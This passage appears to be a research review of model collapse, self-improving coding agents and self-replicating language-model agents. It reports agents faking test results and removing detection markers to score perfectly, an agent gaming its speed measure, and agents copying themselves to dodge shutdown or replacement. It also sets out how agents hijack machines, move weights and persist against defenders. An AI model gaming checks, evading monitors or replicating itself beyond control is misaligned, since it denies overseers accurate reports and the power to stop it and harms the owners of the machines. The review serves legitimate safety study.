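Rare facts can disappear by chance when each new model trains only on the previous model's output. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each model trains on 1,000 documents that the previous model wrote. Even if the previous model reproduces the frequency perfectly, the probability that the fact is missing from the new sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once it is missing, no later generation can learn it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists finite samples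 as one of three sources of error, along with models that cannot represent the true distribution and training that does not find the best available model.

Errors also accumulate in what remains. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the changes in a model's parameters over generations as a random walk. For example, if each generation estimates an average from *n* samples with a known variance σ², the estimate moves by a random step of variance σ²/*n*. After *t* generations the variance is *t*σ²/*n*, which grows without limit unless later generations use more samples.

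Training on real data alongside synthetic data changes the result, but researchers disagree about how much. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that Gerstgrasser and colleagues prevented collapse by training on the original data and all earlier synthetic data. In the example above, the fact would remain in every training set. But if each generation adds as much synthetic data as there was real data, the real share falls to 1% after 99 generations. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who think that accumulating data only delays collapse, and others who found collapse even when real and synthetic data were mixed. The amount of fresh data also matters. In a simulation in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution kept spreading out when fresh samples made up only a tenth of the data.

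Model collapse resembles von Neumann's degenerative construction in that each offspring can do less than its parent, but the causes differ. His simple machines fail because they lack the means to build anything as complicated as themselves. Models in a collapsing line degrade because each passes on a sample of its behaviour instead of its description. Copying the model's weights removes this problem, but making the model larger doesn't. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself, so collapse cannot be evidence for an introspection threshold.

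Hintze's last experiment shows both kinds of inheritance in one system. A language model with 0.6 billion weights carried a genome that trained a new model of the same design from random weights, using text the parent had written. After training on about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of the genomes the child wrote worked, and many were exact copies. On seven tests of knowledge and skill, the child recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. It kept more of the facts for which the parent's confidence was highest. Some of this loss may come from too little training, since the parent had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Hintze measured the loss over only one generation, so the experiment does not show how quickly it would accumulate over several.

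## Agents that rewrite their own code, from 2023

Most self-modifying language-model systems change the model's scaffold and leave its weights unchanged. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. Because it is ordinary code, a model that can write code can also edit its own scaffold.

### What changes, and what decides whether it stays

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, sort these systems by which of four layers they change. The layers are the prompt, which is the shallowest, the memory, the weights, and the scaffold, which is the deepest. In Self-Refine, which works at the prompt layer, a model criticises its own answer and tries again. SkillRL changes its memory by building up a library of skills. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes systems whose procedure for producing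 changes is fixed from systems that can rewrite that procedure. It defines recursive self-improvement by whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next one.

Systems also differ in their test for keeping a change. Self-Refine relies on the model's own judgement, and its gains stop after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models without outside feedback often made their reasoning worse by revising it. Most systems that rewrite code instead use a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked tasks.

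In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes a program's code without necessarily improving it. Some computer viruses do this.
- **Weak recursive self-improvement** raises performance within a fixed method, so its returns diminish.
- **Strong recursive self-improvement** also raises the system's ability to improve itself.

Yudkowsky drew much the same line between the second and third levels with his example of a compiler that speeds itself up only once. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current systems at the second level.

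### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, in 2023. It starts with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve, while the model and the scoring stay fixed. A new improver scores well if the programs it improves do well on benchmark problems. *DARWIN* (2026) compares this test to the principle of the Gödel machine. Some of the improvers the model wrote used known search methods, such as genetic algorithms.

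Later systems rewrote whole agents. Gödel Agent changes its own code while running, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), in which the best agent so far edits the shared code to produce the next one. SICA's reported score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

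### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always builds on its best agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept a branching population instead. Their system starts with one simple agent, which consists of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. It then produces 80 more agents, each in five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
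2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents go on to 200.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

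The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solved 50% and has four such children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solved only 40% but has no children gets 0.27, so the system picks it nearly three times as often. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance.

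On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench agent could view a few lines of a file and replace a single passage, and it made several attempts at a task before a model chose among them. A human programmer might have made the same improvements. Two of the agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

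The SWE-bench scaffold also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not evolved with, from 19% to 59.5%. The best Polyglot scaffold, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, gained only about one point with either Claude model.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the design removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
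| the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| the first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| no archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit hampers all the later ones, and the Polyglot score never rose above its starting point.

The third row matters most for the idea of recursion because the first agent makes every edit, so the editor never improves. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the complete system, so at most about a third of the gain came from agents becoming better editors. Some of the difference may reflect extra spending, since the complete run cost about $22,000 and the other about $10,000. However, 51% of the complete system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the third row, which suggests that the later editors were more reliable.

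### Gaming the measure

In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a test command and a made-up result without running anything. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent later read its own fake log and concluded from it that its code had passed.

The researchers then ran the system with a new goal, which was to score well on a test for faked tool use. The scaffold attached special markers to its records of real tool use, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the model had faked a record. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, and its lineage had tried methods such as deleting results that no tool had produced. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits because it had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and the detector no longer found anything. The agents could not see the detector's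 code while they edited themselves, and this kind of cheating was more common when they could.

The agent with the perfect score changed what its measure of success could observe without changing the measure itself, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does with its delusion box. The agent need not have planned this, because selection favours an edit that prevents detection whatever the reason for making it.

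### Proof against test scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine shares with the original the idea of a program that rewrites itself when the rewrite is worthwhile. They differ in most other respects:

| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for a rewrite | a proof that it raises expected utility | the child runs and can still edit code |
| Evidence of value | covers every case the axioms allow | a score on at most 200 tasks |
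| Later rewrites | the proof takes them into account | the score ignores them |
| After a bad rewrite | the machine may have overwritten the old version | all working ancestors remain |
| Parts it can rewrite | all its software, including the proof searcher | the scaffold |
| Source of the utility function | the designer | the designers, who chose the benchmark |

Testing can reveal improvements that nobody could prove, but a test score is only an estimate. If an agent solves half of 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of 80 such scores is probably partly due to luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine can tolerate such errors because it works on copies in a sandbox, where a bad rewrite wastes one round, whereas a Gödel machine has no other copy to fall back on.

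The score is also local in time. It measures how well an agent solves tasks now, whereas a target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tried to recover this longer view. The group, which includes Schmidhuber, judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

value = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

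Suppose one agent passes 5 of 10 tasks and its three descendants pass 2 of 10 each. Together they pass 11 of 40, so the agent's value is about 28%. Another agent passes only 4, but its three descendants pass 6 each, which gives 22 of 40, or 55%. The search will usually build on the second agent. In the experiments, this estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with long-term improvement on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, while the measures used by SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine never exceeded 0.44. The best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), only two more than the better of the two older methods (53.3%), but the search used less than half the processor time.

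Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a machine with access to the true long-term value of each clade could act as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable, and that only the final agent matters. These assumptions remove much of the difficulty of Schmidhuber's problem, in which the machine loses reward while it searches and cannot start again. In practice, the search can only estimate a clade's value from the descendants it has already produced. Agents still edit only their scaffold, while the model, the search and the benchmark stay fixed.

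People set the utility function in both designs. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its benchmark, but the removed markers show that an agent can still undermine a measure that depends on something it writes.

### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnoses failures by following instructions that people wrote and no agent can change. A second system could improve that step, but improving the second system would require a third, and so on. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this regress by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that edits code in one program. The editing part can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The model and the tests stay fixed, as does the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

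To find out whether the editing part had improved, they first ran the system on two subjects, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a robot. They then moved the result to a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the editing part. It had 50 attempts to produce a better grader:

| Parts moved to the new subject | Median gain in accuracy |
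|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| task-solving part only | 0.10 |
| editing part only | 0.62 |
| both | 0.63 |

The editing part had learned to keep a record of past scores, and notes on which changes had worked and why. This is the clearest sign so far of an improved ability to improve, which Yampolskiy's third level requires. Some of the gain came merely from correcting the format of the answers, since the first grader had scored zero for using the wrong one. When the whole system could go on modifying itself for 200 rounds, it reached 0.64 starting from the transferred agents and 0.61 starting from the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred skill gave the system a head start but did not clearly raise the score it could eventually reach.

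### Making the evaluator editable

Some work, such as a scientific paper, has no automatic test comparable to running code. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve too. In each stage of the search, one frozen evaluator scores all the work. Meanwhile, the system tests rival evaluators on cases with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. If a rival does better, it replaces the old evaluator at the next stage, and the system discards every score that depended on the old one.

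The known cases and the scoring software stay fixed. If they could change too, writers and evaluators might come to favour work that only they rate highly. Even with these fixed parts, the results on paper writing are hard to interpret. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writers' papers, up from 21.8%, but this shows only that AI reviewers preferred them.

The coding results have firmer tests behind them. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the system added an evolved code reviewer to the ordinary tests and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its model:

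| Agent | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a standard scaffold | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| best agent from a search with fixed evaluators | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| best agent from the Red Queen search | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the evolved scaffold helped about as much as extra reasoning did. At high effort it added less than three points, which suggests that a strong model can do part of what the scaffold does when it reasons for longer.

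### An agent that does AI research

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues applied the method to an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). Their system, AIDE², can rewrite how the agent searches, what it remembers and which answer it submits. It keeps a rewrite only if the agent scores higher on data the agent never sees. The models, the spending limit per task and the rule for accepting rewrites stay fixed.

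In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks. On a separate set of tasks, the agent gamed its speed measure in 32% of cases, down from 55%, although nobody had selected for this.

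The final agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed on every case whenever one case failed. The repair was legitimate, but it means that the agent could change part of the evaluation. The agent also added a rule against choosing answers with lucky scores, but the rule never changed which answer it chose.

In the eight-day run, however, the engineers' agent proposed all the rewrites. That agent stayed fixed while it improved another, so the run did not test whether an improved agent gets better at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call the ignition test. An agent from the middle of the run proposed the rewrites in three further runs, and the engineers' agent proposed them in three others. The average final grade was 0.780 with the mid-run agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. Three runs of each are too few to rule out a small advantage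 for the mid-run agent, but the results give no sign that it was better at proposing rewrites.

Other recent systems mostly change how the search works and leave the same parts fixed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases an edit on several tasks at once, or on how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task. Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself during a task. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Dream-RSI improves its exploration strategy by replaying records of earlier searches and does not change the coding agent.

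### Models that write their own training data

All these agents run on a model whose weights never change. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced SEAL (self-adapting language models), which does change its weights. It belongs to a group of systems that, according to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, update their weights with data they generate themselves.

Given a passage of text, the model writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. Software trains a copy of the model on the self-edit, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The software then trains the model on the self-edits that led to the best answers, so that it learns to write better ones. After this training, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone.

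The system could now modify its weights and training data, while the training method and the questions stayed fixed. A model that trains on its own output risks model collapse, but here filtering with the questions removed text that did not help. The filtering did not protect older knowledge, and the model tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

### AI systems that help build their successors

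Because of the computation required, Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not have their system rewrite the program that trains its model, but they hoped a later version would. AI companies already run a slower loop of this kind, in which models help people build the next ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company uses AI in its own research and stated its aim of building an automated AI researcher. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

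In a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. The results ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Google DeepMind had reached a more cautious conclusion in October. AI wrote most of its production code, yet the company found no significant speed-up in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually strong result of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. However, in an interview that The News International reported in late November,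 the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains.

The two companies' figures are compatible because OpenAI counted finished tasks, while DeepMind measured the overall pace of research. If tasks of two to four hours take up 30% of a researcher's time and agents complete 46% of them, that saves about 14% of the time. Research can then go at most 16% faster, and less if people have to check the results or wait for computers. OpenAI's figure also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so part of the rise could come from researchers getting better at judging what agents can do.

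People still do much of the work in this loop. At DeepMind, about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute to them. At OpenAI, people decide which tasks to give the agents, and more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours still need human help or fail. In the smaller experiments, the agents propose and make the edits with little or no help, but people choose the goal, the budget and the cases that count as correct.

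## Language-model agents that copy themselves, from 2024

Instead of rewriting its scaffold, an agent could copy its model and scaffold to another computer and start them there, producing a second agent like itself. Since 2024, experimenters have tested whether agents can do this. How to interpret the results depends on what the agent copies, which parts carry out the copying, and how much of what the agent needs is already provided by its environment.

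### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first complete successes in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They built agents on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, open models with about 70 billion weights each, which anyone can download. Each agent consisted of two running programs: a server that loaded the weights and answered queries, and a scaffold that turned the answers into commands. The researchers told each agent to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if it ended with a second pair of programs that could run without the first. The Qwen agent succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the Llama agent in 5 of 10.

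In three trials the Llama agent did not correctly identify what copying itself required. In some failures it did not start a separate model server for the replica, or started a dummy server instead. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model server because that server might have been blocking the new one. The shutdown also stopped the agent.

Pan and colleagues also told agents to pass the instruction to replicate on to their replicas, and both models produced replicas that copied themselves. In another test, the researchers added code that responded to a shutdown signal by prompting the agent to copy itself first. The agent did so, and its replica had the same code. The agent was carrying out a response to shutdown that the researchers had supplied.

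The group's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems in ten trials each. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. A model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 3. Success rates correlated at 0.69 with the models' scores on a general benchmark.

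This time the agent had to move to a separate virtual machine. The instructions contained the login details, and a service then provided the machine with a powerful graphics processor and basic software. The agent's folder held the weights, the scaffold's code and a script for starting the model server. The agent had to transfer the folder, find and install the missing software packages, and start the model server and the scaffold. The surroundings therefore supplied the computer, permission to use it, and part of the construction procedure.

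Pan and colleagues mainly chose open models because an agent that runs on a closed one, such as OpenAI's o1, cannot access the weights. Its "replica" would query the same server as the original, and both would stop if OpenAI switched that server off.

### RepliBench

Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find its own computers and keep them. UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides the necessary abilities into four domains:

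- obtaining the model's weights from a controlled environment;
- installing and starting the agent on new machines;
- obtaining money or computing power;
- keeping access to the machines and staying outside human control for long periods.

The institute repeatedly broke successful replication down into the abilities it requires, until each was small enough to test. This produced 20 families of tasks. In one, an agent opens an account with a simulated cloud-computing provider. In another, called Recursive Replication, it installs copies of itself across a network, and the test checks whether a copy can do the same. All the tests run in a sandbox.

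None of the seven models in the first round could perform every component. The best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions in 9 families. This standard is fairly lenient, because if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time meets it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%). Allowing ten attempts is reasonable only if the agent can fail without being noticed.

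The models were good at using providers' websites and making cryptocurrency payments, but they all failed the identity check that financial services require. They also struggled to set up agents that would keep running and to get weights past realistic defences. Some models claimed to have finished tasks that they had not started, and others recognised that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, so a low score could understate a model's ability.

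UK AISI treats failure on the components as evidence that a model cannot replicate, but does not treat success on all of them as proof that it can. If four stages are independent, an agent that succeeds at each 80% of the time would complete all four in one pass only 41% of the time. Newer models scored higher. The institute released further results, for the third quarter of 2025, in December 2025, according to the essay *Personality Self-Replicators*.

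### Copies that copy themselves again

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation Palisade Research tested self-replication from start to finish in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to gain control of a second machine they had no access to, install a model and its scaffold there, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new model answered queries.

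| Agent's model | Model installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 | 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 40 |

Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B and from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4.

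The two closed models in the table did not copy themselves, because their weights were on their companies' servers. The experimenters gave them the files of Qwen3.5-122B to install, so their results measure how well they could install another model. The share of successful runs rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

More of Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed at copying than at gaining control. It gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but then handed the copying to a second agent, which often failed to find the model's files.

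In most runs, the experimenters saved a successful replica and started the next round themselves. Replicas of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. Because the targets differed too, one can't conclude from these lower rates that the copies were worse than the original.

In one chain, Qwen3.6-27B and its replicas spread across four machines without further help from the experimenters after a single prompt. The experimenters had provided the machines and arranged for the name in the prompt to lead each agent to the next target. From a machine in Canada, the model installed itself on one in the United States, sent its replica the same prompt and started it. That replica did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next replica to one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in all, and the experimenters then stopped the chain.

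In a minority of successful runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from their own machine, though nobody had suggested this. The offspring was the same, but in these runs the surroundings supplied the description (the weights) as well as the computer.

### Large installers and small devices

These models needed data-centre chips, which are expensive and relatively scarce. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a study of whether agents could spread across cheap household devices instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes two separate demonstrations.

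In one experiment, small open models set up the software needed to run a model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports that the model's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation left notes for the next. The notes let offspring inherit some of their parents' experience, as von Neumann had imagined for his tapes.

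The other demonstration used a network of eight simulated devices with their protection deliberately removed. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights, completed the sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the fifth. It was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each. No other open model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also succeeded. Models small enough for cheap devices could do many of the steps but not reliably finish the sequence.

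Anthropic projected from past progress that models with about 30 billion weights would be able to finish by the end of 2026, but they would still be slow. It ran Gemma 4 26B across 15 Android TV boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At the speeds it measured on such boxes, preparing a new host would take Gemma 71 to 150 hours and Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours.

If each copy of an agent produced another every 28 hours without fail, one would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, but the copies would do that work at the same time. The time needed for each copy would not by itself prevent rapid growth, though failed attempts and the device owners' countermeasures might. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size running Gemma would have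 only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a type of data-centre chip.

### Agents defined by text

An agent that relies on someone else's model can copy itself without copying the model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) considers agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each agent has about 50 kilobytes of text that sets out its personality and instructions and distinguishes it from other OpenClaw agents. The scaffold sends this text to a model, usually on a company's servers, and carries out the commands the model returns.

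To reproduce, the agent rents a server, downloads the scaffold, copies its text files to the server and starts the new instance. A slow home connection of 10 megabits per second can send 50 kilobytes of text in 0.04 seconds, but would take more than nine days to send the weights of a very large model, at about a terabyte.

Such agents could also evolve. A mutation can be as simple as a line that an agent adds to its own files and its replicas inherit. Random changes stop most programs from working, but a model can usually still follow an altered text. The essay predicts that selection will favour agents that are better at spreading, within the limits of the models they use. It recommends testing whether agents can spread in this way and whether they tend to.

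Agents that use a commercial provider's model depend on more outside services than agents that carry their own weights. A hosting company can shut down the server, a model provider can block the queries, and a payment service can cut off the money. An agent might get around one provider's block by switching to another model. RepliBench had already included this kind of replication under the name "API only". According to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic also distinguishes between the two kinds of agent.

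### The parts in each case

Von Neumann's design gives a way to compare these agents. In it, a controller makes a copier duplicate the machine's description and a constructor build a new machine from it.

| | Weights and software | Text files only | One model installing another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Qwen3.6-27B in the four-machine chain | an OpenClaw agent | GLM-5.2 installing Llama 3.1 8B |
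| Description | the weights, scaffold and prompt | about 50 kilobytes of text | the smaller model's weights |
| Copier | file-transfer software, which the agent operates | the same | the same |
| Constructor | the agent, using standard installation software | the provider's model, acting through the scaffold | the larger model, using standard installation software |
| Controller | the agent, following its prompt | the provider's model, following the text | the larger model, following its prompt |
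| Supplied by the environment | computers and standard software | computers, standard software, the scaffold and the model | computers, standard software and the larger model's server |
| Offspring | the same model, which can repeat the process | the same text, which works while a provider serves it | a different model, which cannot repeat the process |
| Result | self-reproduction | copying | construction of something else |

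Qwen3.6-27B reproduced itself by von Neumann's standard. It produced a working system of its own kind, which did the same in turn, and the offspring would have inherited any change to the prompt or scaffold. Its weights were also used in two ways. File-transfer software copied them without interpreting them, and a running server used them to produce the behaviour that directed the copying. The agent didn't build a computer, just as von Neumann's machine doesn't build its grid or the grid's rule. Langton's loop had already been disputed on the grounds that its surroundings supplied too much, and these agents are open to the same objection.

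The OpenClaw agent copies its text but does not build the model that processes it. A thousand such agents could share one model, and all would stop if its provider cut them off. By von Neumann's standard this is copying rather than self-reproduction, because the constructor is outside the system. If one instead treats the model as part of the environment, like the simulated processor in Tierra, the agents do reproduce. This second view is better for predicting whether they will spread and evolve, since selection requires only that inherited differences affect how many copies each agent leaves.

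When a model installs a different model rather than a copy of itself, what happens next depends on what the new model can do. Llama 3.1 8B could not continue the sequence, so that line ended after one generation, much as von Neumann feared for machines that build only simpler machines. Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B, which can copy itself in some runs. A model with no access to its own weights could therefore start a line of other models that reproduce. Von Neumann left open how the first self-reproducing machine would arise, and in this case another machine could build it.

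### How much the experiments prove

In all the main experiments, people told the agents to replicate. The agents can still be said to have reproduced, because von Neumann's controller also does only what its designer built it to do. In the four-machine chain, each agent also passed the instruction on with the rest of its description. The instruction does limit what the experiments can show about what agents will do unasked, and Air and colleagues state that they measured capability, not propensity. They cite an experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure, and another in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning that they would be replaced. Pan and colleagues also report that agents working on an unrelated task noticed a planned shutdown and copied themselves first. In these tests, the experimenters had created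 both the threat and the opportunity. An agent also doesn't need to be inclined to replicate if a person orders it to, and in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that criminals using agents worried them more than agents acting alone.

The targets in the Palisade study were easy, since each had a single deliberate weakness and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such environments to "soft jelly". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw signs of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's study, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged, as Volný reports, that it had not shown an agent spreading between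 real consumer devices. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform against networks that people actively defend. They are better evidence about the other half of the task, installing a working model on a machine the agent already controls, where most of Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed.

The weights are also hard to hide. O'Reilly pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. The transfer takes at least 13 minutes at a gigabit per second, and downloading the weights from a public library instead would move just as much data. But the amount an agent has to send may shrink as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-122B, which has more than four times as many weights.

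Finally, a replica has to last long enough to reproduce. If it makes *k* attempts before someone shuts it down, and each succeeds with probability *p*, it leaves *pk* offspring on average. The population can keep growing only if

*pk* > 1

At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, each replica needs more than three attempts on average. The copies in the four-machine chain took about 54 minutes each, so if failed attempts take as long, a replica must survive for nearly three hours. If better defences cut the success rate to 2%, it needs more than 50 attempts, or about 45 hours, and each attempt gives someone another chance to notice it. Persistence was one of the domains where models did worst in RepliBench's first results, and no experiment described here measured how long replicas would survive while people tried to remove them.

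### Resources, opposition and motive

Von Neumann's theory does not give values for *p* or *k*, because he left out most of what determines them. His floating parts were unlimited and free to take, he postponed the question of energy, and his machine in the 29-state automaton built its copy in empty space. An agent on a network has to pay for or take computers that belong to someone. Moore's limit on growth does not directly apply either, because a computer on the internet can reach distant machines as easily as nearby ones. A population of agents could keep doubling until it ran short of machines it could use.

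The owners of those machines can also respond by repairing a weakness, disconnecting a computer or blocking a provider's account, and each of these can lower the success rate for many replicas at once. Von Neumann did not consider an opponent that studies a self-reproducing machine and changes its surroundings to stop it.

Von Neumann's machine has no motive, whereas an agent with a goal could copy itself to further that goal, for example so that the copy can continue its task after a shutdown. Whether copying is worthwhile depends on what the copy will pursue and what the agent would give up or risk by trying, which are questions for a theory of rational agents.
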